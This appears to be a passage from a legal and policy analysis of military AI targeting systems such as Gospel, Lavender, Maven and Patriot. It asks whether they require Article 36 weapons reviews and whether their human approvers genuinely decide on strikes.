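All five tests cover at least part of Iron Dome, because its interceptors destroy enemy rockets and the Protocol's definition of an attack includes defence, but they differ on the rest. Buchan treats the whole of Iron Dome as one weapon system, since nothing interrupts the chain from identifying a rocket to firing at it. A literal reading of the 1979 regulation covers only the interceptor, because it assumes that a component matters only if it does the damage itself. That reading would exempt the software that determines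 when an autonomous weapon fires, which a lawyer reviewing the weapon would surely want to examine first.

The Dutch and Swiss test instead requires a component to belong to a weapon. The same radar is therefore covered when it guides a missile battery, but may not be when it stands on a hill and reports to a headquarters. Gospel falls outside the test because it is not part of a weapon, not because a person approves its suggestions. A Patriot battery's radar, by contrast, is a critical component of the weapon even in manual mode.

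Connecting a support system to a weapon could therefore change whether the system counts as a weapon, means or method of warfare, even if people still made every decision. Blanchard and Bruun describe experimental programmes that link decision-support software to real-time fire control, so that the AI can automatically cue a weapon for its user. Such software looks much more like a critical component. Maven is somewhere in between, because its users can order a strike on screen but the aircraft could carry out the same strike on a radio order.

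McClelland and Klonowska distinguish the map from Gospel by what the software does to the information. A person puts the labels on the map, whereas Gospel makes an assessment that an analyst would otherwise have made. This distinction does not depend on how much harm a mistake could do. If a map wrongly labelled the flour store in the earlier example as a rocket depot, the coalition might bomb it just as readily as if a program had recommended it. On McClelland's test, Article 36 would cover only part of Maven. It would not cover displaying an air base whose position somebody has entered, but it would probably cover ranking the aircraft that could strike it.

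How Lavender should be classified depends on whether it scores people, which is disputed. If it does, it produces a target profile in McClelland's sense and meets Klonowska's criteria. If it is only a database, as the IDF maintains, it might only store what analysts already know. But the IDF says its purpose is to cross-reference intelligence, which could mean anything from listing two reports about the same man side by side to inferring from them that he belongs to Hamas.

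An alert from Where's Daddy? is close to the simple transfer of data that McClelland excluded. But officers also learn from the alert when and where they can strike, so it fits better than Gospel or Lavender with the ICRC's idea of software that influences how a force uses its weapons.

### Buchan's argument about the Israeli systems

Human Rights Watch concluded that the Israeli tools are not weapons. Buchan can accept this because he classifies the tools as means of warfare. His argument has the following steps.

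1. Article 36 covers means of warfare that are not weapons.
2. Equipment is a means of warfare if it has a direct impact on a force's offensive capability.
3. Equipment that collects and processes information used in targeting has such an impact.
4. Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? do this, because they help people identify enemy fighters and structures.
5. They are therefore means of warfare.

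None of the premises concerns who decides to attack, so Buchan holds that the conclusion stands "even though final targeting decisions lie with human operators". He also describes the tools in a way that is quite favourable to Israel, with analysts examining the suggestions and senior intelligence officers making the final decisions on targets. His argument therefore does not depend on the claim that officers approved names in 20 seconds.

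A state that still equates means with weapons would reject the first premise. A state could also reject the second, which is McClelland's proposal and not part of the treaty, though Klonowska traces the modern reading of "means" largely to him. The third premise needs the most support. Buchan takes it from a SIPRI study by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen, who were writing about surveillance systems. As stated, the premise would cover a terrain map, since targeting staff use maps and the software behind them processes data. But Buchan excludes software that maps the battlefield or helps aircraft and ships navigate. He must be relying on something narrower, perhaps that the software must help pick out targets.

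There is evidence that at least one of the tools affects offensive capability. If Kochavi's figures are right, Gospel greatly increased the supply of targets, which the air force had run out of in earlier wars. When a force is short of targets, software that supplies more of them lets it make more attacks, much as extra aircraft would if it were short of aircraft. The figures do not show how many of the additional targets were lawful, but that is a question for the review and does not affect whether Gospel needs one.

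### Analysts and databases

A critic could object that "direct impact" covers far too much. The analyst who notices trucks at the warehouse and nominates it as a target influences what the coalition bombs at least as much as any program does. Perhaps the database where she looks up the building's owner does too. If both have a direct impact on offensive capability, nearly everything in a headquarters is a means of warfare and the term no longer distinguishes anything.

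A human analyst is not equipment. McClelland's definition covers "items of equipment", and Article 36 applies to things that a state develops, acquires or adopts. That settles the question of wording, but a critic can fairly ask why the law should require a review of a program and not of a person doing the same job.

One reason to review targeting software is that it repeats its mistakes. Two analysts will usually make different mistakes, and one may notice the other's, but a program trained on a bad definition makes the same mistake wherever the same pattern appears. Lavender's training data, for example, reportedly included civil defence workers. Testers can look for such an error before anyone uses the program, and their findings will apply to later cases. This is less true of software that keeps learning in use. Buchan warns that even thorough testing may not reveal how such software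 will behave later, which is a reason to repeat the review.

Databases are harder to exclude, and here the objection succeeds against Buchan's wording, because a database of enemy units does collect and process information that staff use in targeting. Klonowska's requirement that the item interpret, translate or filter the information would exclude a plain store of records and still cover a program that scores people. But the line is not sharp, because even a simple spreadsheet that ranks buildings by the number of trucks outside them interprets data.

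It may be best to accept that such a spreadsheet is covered if a force intends to choose targets with it. McClelland meant the category to be broad, since he put a mine-clearance vehicle within Article 36 even though he thought it might raise no legal difficulty. Classifying something as a means of warfare does not ban it, and a lawyer could review a simple tool quickly. The objection would be more serious if Article 36 required states to scrutinize every spreadsheet as closely as a missile, but it does not.

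### Harm that depends on a human decision

One might conclude that software such as Gospel is too far removed from the violence to fall under Article 36, because its recommendations can injure people only if someone acts on them.

This is a convincing argument that Gospel is not a weapon. Gospel carries out no act of violence, and nobody could attack a building with it alone. But the modern category of "means" exists for equipment that is not a weapon, so the fact that Gospel does not itself injure anyone is not an objection to Buchan. The critic has to argue instead that a human decision between the software and the bomb makes the software's impact indirect.

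McClelland called a mine-clearance vehicle's contribution to offensive capability direct, even though the vehicle only opens a lane through a minefield and a commander must still decide whether to send troops through it. If that later decision does not exclude the vehicle from being a weapon, means or method of warfare, it is hard to see why a later human decision should exclude software such as Gospel, which proposes buildings to bomb. The vehicle makes an attack physically possible, whereas Gospel affects what people believe about a target. That difference seems a reason for more legal scrutiny, since a false belief about a target can lead directly to an unlawful attack.

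Klonowska supports her view by comparing such software with cyber tools. A computer worm has no physical effect of its own. Stuxnet, for example, disrupted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by interfering with the machinery that ran the centrifuges. Lawyers have nevertheless come to accept that states should review such tools. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an expert guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, calls for legal review of "cyber means of warfare", and Klonowska reports that many states already carry out such reviews. She concludes that Article 36 now covers items that cause harm through a chain of effects. She excludes cyber espionage, which only collects information.

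Two other sources support the comparison up to a point, since neither requires software to touch the thing it damages. In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) considered how code on a thumb drive could be a weapon when the user releases it by pressing a key. Following the legal scholar Michael Schmitt, he answered that it depends on the violent consequences the designer or user intends. Austria's 2024 position includes in "means of warfare" any software "used, designed or intended to be used to conduct an attack" by cyber means, as quoted in *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, a page from the CCDCOE, the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia.

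The comparison is imperfect, however, because a worm, once released, can do damage without any further decision to attack. Between Gospel's suggestion and the bomb, at least two people are supposed to decide, and either can say no. The cyber examples show only that harm may pass through several machines and still count. The mine-clearance vehicle is a better precedent for harm that depends on a human choice. Austria's wording separates the two cases, since Stuxnet's makers designed it to carry out an attack, while the IDF says it uses Gospel to find things for analysts to examine.

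Not everyone accepts the cyber precedent. David Fidler of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, writes that Jeffrey Biller and Schmitt later argued that cyber capabilities can be methods of warfare but are neither weapons nor means. According to Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, Schmitt's reason is that, unlike physical weapons, such tools do not directly cause the final effect on the target. Schmitt was the general editor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, so leading experts disagree on this point. The blog adds that most published state positions on cyber operations refer to "means and methods" together and give no criteria for telling them apart.

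If a worm that wrecks machinery is too indirect to be a means of warfare, Gospel can hardly be one. But Article 36 also covers methods, so a state that agreed with Biller and Schmitt would still have to ask whether its use of Gospel is a method. Buchan notes that Klonowska, in a longer study, concluded that decision-support systems are at least methods. A state can also avoid the argument by requiring reviews under its own rules. The U.S. Air Force (2011) revised its instruction on legal reviews, changing its definition of "weapon" and requiring a review of cyber capabilities intended for cyberspace operations. The Pentagon could likewise require a review of Maven without first deciding whether it is a weapon, means or method of warfare.

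Calling the Israeli practice a method would change what a review covers. A review of Lavender as a means would concentrate on the software, including its training data and errors. A review of a method would have to cover the army's general practice of marking people by machine, having officers check the names, and waiting for an alert that a man had come home. The 20-second checks and the preference for striking men at home that officers described would be part of that method if they were standard practice. If they were only the habits of some officers during a few weeks, they would be closer to the tactics that Buchan and McClelland exclude from Article 36.

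## Which rules apply under each classification

If a state accepts that Gospel or Maven is a weapon, means or method of warfare, it has a reason to check that the software is lawful before using it, and a duty to do so under Additional Protocol I. If it decides that the software is none of these, that duty does not apply. The rules on attacks stay the same, because an attacker must distinguish fighters from civilians whether a missile's sensor or an analyst identified the target. The classification therefore mostly affects what a state must do before anyone uses the software. Several other rules also depend on it, including the Pentagon's directive on autonomy and any treaty from the UN talks in Geneva.

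### What happens in a legal review

According to Buchan, a state must begin a review as soon as it studies a new weapon, means or method of warfare, including when it pays a company or a university to do the research. Lawyers can be brief at this stage, but they look more closely once development begins and check again before the force buys the item or puts it into service. Surveillance software developed for the police needs a review as soon as the state decides it would be useful in war.

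A state that buys targeting software has to review it and cannot rely on the seller's opinion or another state's review. McClelland, the British Army lawyer, warned that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality". The buyer may also combine the product with something the seller never considered. For example, new questions arise when an army connects a program that scores people to one that reports when those people get home.

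Article 36 leaves the form of the review to each state, so a standing committee or a single official can do it. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* reports that most of its experts thought advice from a commander's legal adviser could be enough for cyber tools. Buchan doubts that this would work for complex AI, since an adviser in the field may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineers to ask.

Reviewers need to understand how the makers trained the system, how it performed in tests and what effects it is likely to have. For Lavender, they would want to know whom the training data counted as a "Hamas operative", which kinds of people the program wrongly marked, and whether an officer could spot such a mistake from what the screen showed. Good test results might not satisfy them. Buchan points out that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes civilians from combatants so well, its success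 may be "more luck than judgement". The system may fail in surroundings its training data did not cover. An enemy can also deceive it, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes the bus for a military transport.

The reviewers then ask whether any specific rule prohibits the item. No treaty specifically bans software that recommends targets, so a review of Gospel would depend on general rules such as distinction. Buchan stresses that reviewers judge the normal or expected use of an item and need not consider every way someone might misuse it.

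Reviewers must apply all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law. Human rights law could matter a good deal for Lavender, which reportedly draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's residents. Lawyers disagree about whether a state owes a right to privacy to people outside its territory, and about how far that right survives in war. States party to the European Convention on Human Rights must also consider the European Court of Human Rights' eight-part test for mass surveillance. Some lawyers would also have reviewers ask whether a system offends "the principles of humanity". The phrase comes from the Martens Clause, an old provision protecting people in cases that treaties do not cover. Buchan thinks state practice does not support adding this question, and he uses the clause only as a guide to interpreting other rules.

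A reviewer can also approve a system with conditions on its use. Buchan imagines an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable terrain and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed in bad weather. The reviewer can approve it and give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it. Australia's guide to legal reviews provides for such approvals, with "employment considerations" attached. A reviewer could approve Gospel only for the types of building on which testers had tried it, and on condition that an analyst opens the intelligence behind each suggestion. If no conditions would make the use lawful, the state cannot field the system.

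### Retraining and new uses

Buchan thinks an existing system becomes "new" only after a material change, so states need not review every software update. Some states promise more frequent reviews. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2016 that "any change" in a system's use or capability would lead to a further review, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) also argues that one review before deployment is not enough for machine-learning models that change afterwards.

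It can be hard to tell whether retraining has made a material difference. If an army retrains a program like Lavender on newer data, a sample check might find, as before, that 90 per cent of the people it marks belong to the armed group. That figure would be the same even if the old version's mistakes were mostly police officers and the new version's were mostly aid workers. An army could guard against this by keeping a fixed set of test cases and sending the program back to the lawyers whenever its answers on them changed by more than an agreed amount. That would take less work than a full review every week and be safer than relying on the overall accuracy figure.

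A change in use can also make a system new, even if its code stays the same. Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and its operators found by experimenting that they could use it for targeting. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and argue that it should trigger a fresh review. On this approach, replacing Claude in Maven would matter more if staff used the language model to propose courses of action than if they used it to summarise documents.

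Buchan adds that a state must repeat a review when its legal obligations change. If the Geneva talks produced a binding treaty, each state that joined would have to review the affected systems again.

### Which states hold reviews

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct legal reviews. Buchan takes the second figure from a 2019 article, so it may be out of date, and some states may hold reviews without saying so. Still, he concludes that many parties to the treaty probably do not comply with Article 36.

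Israel and the United States are the only states outside the treaty known to carry out reviews. The United States does so as policy and has said that it does not regard Article 36 as customary law. Israel told a UN meeting in 2016 that reviews were "the best instrument" for making sure a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but it did not accept that it had to hold them. Article 36 as a treaty rule therefore does not oblige Israel to review Gospel, even if Gospel is a means of warfare.

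Two arguments would give Israel and the United States a duty anyway. Assaad and Dorsey hold that Article 36 arguably reflects customary law, which would bind both. This is hard to show when so few of the treaty's members seem to comply and the two non-members that hold reviews do not say that custom requires them. Buchan prefers to rely on the duty in the Geneva Conventions "to respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. He reasons that a state can hardly ensure respect for the law if it fields equipment without checking whether it can use that equipment lawfully. This duty is narrower than Article 36 because it requires a check only before fielding and only against humanitarian law. But it covers means and methods of warfare as well as weapons, so on his view the Pentagon would have to check Maven if Maven is a means of warfare. The Pentagon's policy covers Maven only if it is part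 of a weapon system.

States usually keep reviews secret for security reasons, so outsiders cannot tell whether a state has reviewed a particular program, what the reviewers found or what conditions they set. France has proposed that states exchange information about their review procedures and agree on best practices. This would help states that have no procedure yet, but it would not reveal what any state had concluded about its own targeting software.

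### Whether Gospel and Lavender could pass

Even if Israel reviewed its tools carefully, Gospel and Lavender "could, in principle, satisfy the formal criteria" in Assaad and Dorsey's view, because the problem lies less in their design than in how the army uses them. A program breaks no rule by suggesting buildings to an analyst, but problems begin when it suggests so many that nobody has time to check them. If they are right, classifying the tools as means of warfare would lead to a review that the tools could pass without making civilians any safer.

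An Article 36 review covers a system's expected use. States must determine whether using it would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so a review of the software alone would be incomplete. If an army plans to produce hundreds of targets a day and has only enough analysts to spend a minute on each, the reviewers know this before the war starts. They can require more analysts or a cap on the number of suggestions. Assaad and Dorsey would probably agree, since they want reviews to become robust enough to cover the manner and context of use.

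Such a legal review might have made a difference when, by the officers' account, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists after checking a sample. The reviewer would have had to ask how officers would find the one in ten people listed wrongly, since a quick check that the person was a man would not reveal these errors.

But a condition works only if people obey it. The IDF already says that a person's presence in Lavender is not enough to make him a target, which is the kind of condition a reviewer might impose. The officers describe a period when, in practice, it nearly was enough. If they are right, the army had a suitable rule but no way to enforce it under pressure. Reviewers could ask for logs of how long an officer looked at each file, and for someone outside the targeting unit to read them, because violations might otherwise go unnoticed.

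### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2012 text, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that needs no further human action once activated. The official in charge of the 2023 update told reporters that the directive bans no weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). It does require that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

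The directive does not apply to a program that only recommends targets unless the program is part of a weapon system. If software in an air-defence battery points out possible targets to the operator, the battery counts as a semi-autonomous weapon system and the directive applies. Software that does the same for a planner in a headquarters is not part of any weapon, so on the ordinary reading the directive does not apply. Maven is harder to classify now that its users can order a strike from the same screen that shows them the recommendation.

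The directive is under revision. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that told the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The deadline fell in early September, as NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* noted. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, which would require a new definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted the idea, recommending systems such as Maven could become weapon systems under US policy and fall under the Pentagon's requirement to review weapon systems. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the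 existing definitions instead.

The revision could also weaken the requirements for systems that are already covered. A week after the memorandum, US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it fielded weapons faster, shortened their testing or reduced the room for human judgement. The Pentagon had already decided to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Under such contracts, a supplier cannot hold the military to stricter limits than the law does, so which rules apply to software like Maven and what they require matter more.

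### The talks in Geneva

States discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has worked on the subject since 2016. Its mandate covers only autonomous weapons, so Gospel, Lavender and Maven are outside it as long as a person orders each strike.

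The talks reached a decision point in November 2026, when the convention's 128 member states met for a review conference. Seven of them (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) wanted a binding protocol. They had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027, according to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution that Løvold cited as evidence of broad support for international controls on AI weapons.

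The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and after that states will decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The outcome kept Schialer's two-year period but dropped the commitment to a protocol. The convention works by consensus, so a single state can block a decision. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from major military powers including the United States and Russia, while Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, says Russia blocked formal negotiations.

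The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argues that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous technologies. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The coalition criticised the new mandate as diluted, while Switzerland, whose ambassador presided over the conference, called the mandate a "significant step forward".

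Even the protocol that the seven states wanted might not change how armed forces use systems that make recommendations, and it might make these systems more attractive. If a treaty restricts weapons that act without human intervention, an army can avoid the restriction by having someone press a button after each recommendation. Blanchard and Bruun warn that a support system can become a de facto autonomous weapon when its operator passively approves what it proposes. A treaty that applied only to systems with no human step would not cover this case.

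### The General Assembly and the European Union

The UN General Assembly's work covers military AI as a whole, including software that recommends targets. Blanchard and Bruun cite Resolution 79/239 of December 2024 to show that states agree that military AI must comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for legal decisions. The ICRC's 2025 submission on decision-support software responded to this resolution, as did papers from researchers and peace groups. It is easier to pass a text in the Assembly than in Geneva because the Assembly votes by majority. But its resolutions do not bind states, and the agreement that humans remain responsible gives little guidance on how long an officer must spend on a file.

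The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the most detailed law on AI, but Article 2(3) excludes systems marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private contractor. A program built only to recommend military targets is therefore outside the Act whether it is classified as a weapon, a decision-maker or a decision aid. The preamble justifies the exclusion partly on the ground that public international law is the more appropriate framework for military AI. That leaves targeting software to the rules already described, most of which apply to it only in part.

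The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. A company that sells one data platform to both an army and a police force must still comply with the Act for the police version. According to the preamble, military software also comes under the Act if someone later uses it for civilian or law-enforcement purposes. A system that moves from the police to the army might therefore leave the Act's scope at about the time Article 36 starts to require its review.

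### Proposals for recommending systems

Blanchard and Bruun, who work at SIPRI, set out three ways for states to deal with decision-support systems internationally. Each has a cost.

States could add AI decision-support systems to the existing talks on autonomous weapons. Participants have spent a decade on how humans and machines share targeting decisions, and much of what they have learned would carry over. However, they avoid focusing on any particular technology, so questions about AI and its data might get little attention. Decision-support systems also have far more uses than autonomous weapons, so the experts would have to focus on the few systems that most resemble weapons or spread their time over everything from intelligence analysis to supply planning.

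A separate process would avoid that problem. States could create one in the General Assembly, in the series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), or as a working group within the Geneva talks. The new process could borrow from the regulation of AI in medicine and policing, and take up surveillance and privacy, which the talks on autonomous weapons have largely neglected. But states would first have to agree on what to discuss and find people who understand it. The two processes might also produce conflicting rules for the same equipment. For example, one set of rules might apply to the Patriot in manual mode and another in auto-fire.

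The third option is to take no action specific to these systems and hope that general work on military AI will influence them too. This is flexible and needs the fewest resources, but it would probably produce broad principles with no detailed measures against problems such as officers approving recommendations without reading them.

Blanchard and Bruun do not choose among the options, but they recommend that states consider a dedicated process. The outcome in Geneva has strengthened the case for such a process since they wrote in June 2025. The experts now have two years to draft a text that every state must accept, and adding Gospel and Maven to their agenda would give reluctant governments more to object to. A process in the General Assembly could start without unanimous consent, but if the major military powers stayed out, it might have little effect on the armies that use these systems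 most.

*AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, by Article 36, a campaign group named after the treaty rule, calls on states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until international rules exist. The rules it proposes would prevent AI from being the "primary basis" for life-and-death decisions. States would have to disclose which AI targeting functions they use and what harm these have caused, and keep records that let others trace how a target was produced. People would also have a right to refuse the use of their personal data in such systems.

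The campaigners' "primary basis" rule is stricter than the IDF's stated policy that its tools cannot be the sole basis for a target. A Lavender marking plus one weak corroborating report might satisfy the IDF's policy, but the campaigners' rule would require the other evidence to be the main reason for the nomination. It would be hard to say exactly when that requirement was met, but an investigator could at least ask whether the analyst would have nominated the man without the marking.

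The right to refuse is less practical. An army at war will not ask the enemy's population for consent, and members of an armed group would be the most likely to refuse. The proposal makes more sense when applied to companies, which could be required not to pass their customers' data to a targeting program.

Some states would object to the halt because AI might help protect civilians, for example by noticing people near a target whom an analyst had missed. The campaign group answers that hypothetical benefits should not outweigh the harm seen in actual wars, where the pattern so far has been more attacks with little human evaluation. That is a fair reply to a general promise of precision, but it is weaker against a specific tool that has been shown to reduce errors, which a complete halt would also stop. Disclosure would help identify such tools, and states could begin it without agreeing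 on whether any of them is a weapon.

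## When a decision aid becomes the decision-maker

A targeting system can be a means of warfare and still leave every decision to a person. Whether it does is a separate question, and the answer determines whether armed forces are right when they say that a human decides.

A system counts as a decision aid only if its user could have decided otherwise. This may mean only that the rules allowed the user to refuse, or it may also mean that the user would have refused if there had been a good reason to, which requires knowing enough to recognise the reason. The IDF's account of its approval procedure shows that officers were allowed to refuse. Critics mostly complain that officers would not have refused even if there had been a good reason to.

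### From describing to executing

Software can contribute to an attack in four ways. Blanchard and Bruun write that decision-support systems can describe, predict or recommend, and Bode (2025) makes the same division in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*. Autonomous weapon systems add the fourth by executing the attack. In the warehouse example, the four would look like this.

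| Function | What the software does | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Describe | Labels the vehicles outside as military trucks | Work out what the trucks are doing there and whether it matters |
| Predict | Gives an 80 per cent chance that rockets will leave tonight | Decide whether to respond, and how |
| Recommend | Proposes bombing the warehouse before dark | Accept, reject or change the proposal |
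| Execute | Recognises a rocket truck on the road and strikes it | Nothing, unless someone can stop the strike in time |

One program may do several of these things. The scale shows how much of the reasoning the software has done before a person sees the output, but not how much the output affects the attack. A program that wrongly describes the flats across the street as empty could contribute more to a bombing than one that recommends it, because an officer may question a recommendation but take a description as fact. *Stop Saying "AI"* notes that software for processing intelligence and software for nominating targets can make the same mistakes. It describes nomination as more dangerous because people can hand the software the choice of whom to kill.

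Blanchard and Bruun distinguish autonomous weapons from decision-support systems by who decides on the particular target. With an autonomous weapon, people decide in advance and in general terms, for example that any rocket truck on a certain road is a target, and the weapon applies that decision to individual trucks. With a support system, the user interprets the output and decides about each truck. The distinction is clear as long as users do interpret the output.

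### The argument that the approver decides

The usual defence of systems such as Gospel and Maven has this form.

1. The system cannot apply force.
2. A person with authority may refuse each nomination.
3. Someone who may refuse an attack and lets it go ahead has decided on it.
4. The decision to attack is therefore that person's.

Officials tend to leave out the third step, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

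The first premise is true of Gospel and Lavender, but it shows little by itself. A general who orders an air strike from headquarters cannot drop the bomb either, yet he has made a decision. The premise does establish that nothing happens until somebody acts on the systems' output.

The second premise describes the rules correctly, but a rule can be met on paper without being met in practice. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this happened in US air defence, where Hawley worked for more than 35 years, later as an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory. Automated systems had to operate under "positive human control", a phrase that nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials and developers thought they had met the requirement if there was little more than "a warm body" at the control station.

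The third premise conflates two meanings of "decision", authorisation and judgement. A clerk who countersigns payments without reading them has authorised every one, but he has not judged that any was due. Holland Michel, in his report for the ICRC, uses the word to mean authorisation when he writes that only a human can make a decision, even if it is simply to do exactly what the software proposes. In that sense the argument succeeds, and an officer who approves a strike has always decided on it. But the rules on attacks also require judgements, such as whether the expected deaths are excessive, and an officer can authorise an attack without making them.

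### The argument that the system decides

The opposing argument starts from results.

1. A decision belongs to whatever settles the outcome.
2. An approver who never refuses settles nothing.
3. The system's nominations then settle the outcome.
4. The decision to attack is therefore the system's.

Holland Michel comes close to this conclusion himself. He writes that when a system is complex enough, the user decides only whether to trust it, and the software becomes similar to a decision-making system.

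The first premise is too broad. Fog over an airfield may determine whether a strike takes place without deciding anything. An informant who lies about the warehouse may cause the coalition to bomb it, but the commander still makes the decision, based on false information. So even decisive causal influence is not enough to make something the decision-maker. A critic could narrow the premise to say that whatever selects the outcome from a range of options makes the decision. That would exclude fog but include a program that scores buildings and proposes some of them as targets.

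Wood (2026), a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, argues in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* that software cannot make decisions, because it turns inputs into outputs and is not an agent. He gives the example of a smart thermostat that learns how warm its owner feels. One day the owner wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the office, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition suffers from the cold. The owner forgot to allow for the colleague, and it would be odd to add that the thermostat decided to make him cold.

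Wood assumes this view of agency without arguing for it at length. Others reject it. Bode thinks agency emerges from the interaction between people and machines and may lie nearer to one or the other. *Can AI behave ethically during military crises? (2026)* describes decision-support systems as active participants rather than passive tools. Both descriptions fit how this software changes its users' work, but they are less useful for establishing who decided on a particular attack.

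The criticism of Lavender does not depend on whether software can decide. If it cannot, and an officer approved a name without considering the evidence, then nobody judged whether that man was a fighter. People did make other decisions, such as what score was high enough, but those applied to everyone at once. People who say "the machine decided" may loosely mean that nobody made the judgement the law requires.

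The second premise also needs correcting. An officer who approves everything still determines whether there are any attacks, since they would stop if he stopped approving them, but he has no effect on which people or buildings the force attacks.

An officer who has approved every nomination may still be willing to reject a bad one. If every nomination in a week is sound, an officer who would have rejected a flour store and one who would have approved it have identical records, but only the first could have decided otherwise in the stronger sense. Wood draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when those actions respond to reasons. Applying this to an approving officer means asking whether the officer would have rejected a bad nomination.

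### Advice compared with autonomy

Wood argues that a system that only advises can leave people with less of the decision than a weapon that attacks without them. He calls a system "will-extending" if it carries out what its user has already decided, and "will-offloading" if its user defers to it.

In his example, a combatant wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map. Before launching an autonomous weapon, he has to consider which vehicles might be there, whether the sensors could mistake a bulldozer for a tank, and whether it would be safer to attack at night. The weapon selects the individual vehicles only after he has thought these questions through. The user of a system that recommends targets starts after the software has produced an answer, which influences how he sees the evidence. If he comes to trust the system more than himself, he may stop making moral choices,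 even though he approves every strike.

Wood considers an objection to this. Someone also sets a support system's parameters in advance, so a senior intelligence officer who sets them and tells his analysts to act on the results seems to be doing the same as the combatant. Wood answers that the combatant must consider the whole context of the engagement beforehand, whereas a support system gives its recommendation before the human user is involved.

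That answer is not fully convincing. The senior officer could consider carefully whom a given threshold would include, and the combatant could launch his weapon without thinking about bulldozers. Wood assumes competent users acting in good faith, which makes the autonomous weapon look better, and he accepts that some support systems help people judge. His comparison shows that the presence of a human step is a poor measure of how much human judgement went into an attack, but not that advisory systems as a class are worse.

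### The Patriot in 2003

The Patriot missile system, which has manual and automatic modes, is a useful test of both arguments. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), the crew's tactical control officer identifies the aircraft and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile.

In principle, a person decides whether to approve each launch when a Patriot missile system is in manual mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a friendly British Tornado and a friendly US Navy F-18, and the F-18 case does not fit either description.

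After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any further launch. They left the system in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. Radar interference then produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning for the units to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor's seeker picked up the F-18 instead.

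A person with authority gave an order that the missile needed in order to launch, but he did not decide to fire it. The case therefore counts against the premise that someone who may refuse an attack and lets it go ahead has decided on it. But it does not show that the Patriot decided. Commanders had chosen to leave the automatic mode on, and they had made readying a launcher the last human step before launch without making sure that the person taking that step understood it. The crew could also have aborted the missile in flight. An Army board later found that they had enough evidence to do so, though Hawley suspected that this finding reflected hindsight.

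Switching to manual mode would have prevented this accident, since the system would have waited for authorisation, but it would not necessarily have led to good decisions. Hawley reports that after the 1991 Gulf War the Army reduced its crews' training and experience and encouraged them to trust the system without question. Such a crew may authorise whatever the screen shows. He concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A review by his laboratory, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*, also blamed designers for automating functions without considering the effect on the operators, whose role became a by-product of the automation.

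Turning on automatic mode can also be a sound human decision. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to work through each engagement, and Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a large salvo. In that case people decide earlier, when they judge that the sky contains missiles and no friendly aircraft and turn on automatic mode.

### A recommender wired to fire control

A person can still make the decision to fire when a recommending system is connected to a weapon. Suppose the software sends a target's coordinates to a gun and turns the barrel, but the gun fires only when an operator presses a button. The operator still decides, but the connection removes a chance to catch mistakes, because a planner would previously have radioed the target to a gun crew, and one of them might have noticed an error. If the gun fires after ten seconds unless the operator objects, it meets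 the definition of an autonomous weapon system, whatever its makers call it. Bode and others call this time-limited veto having a human "on the loop".

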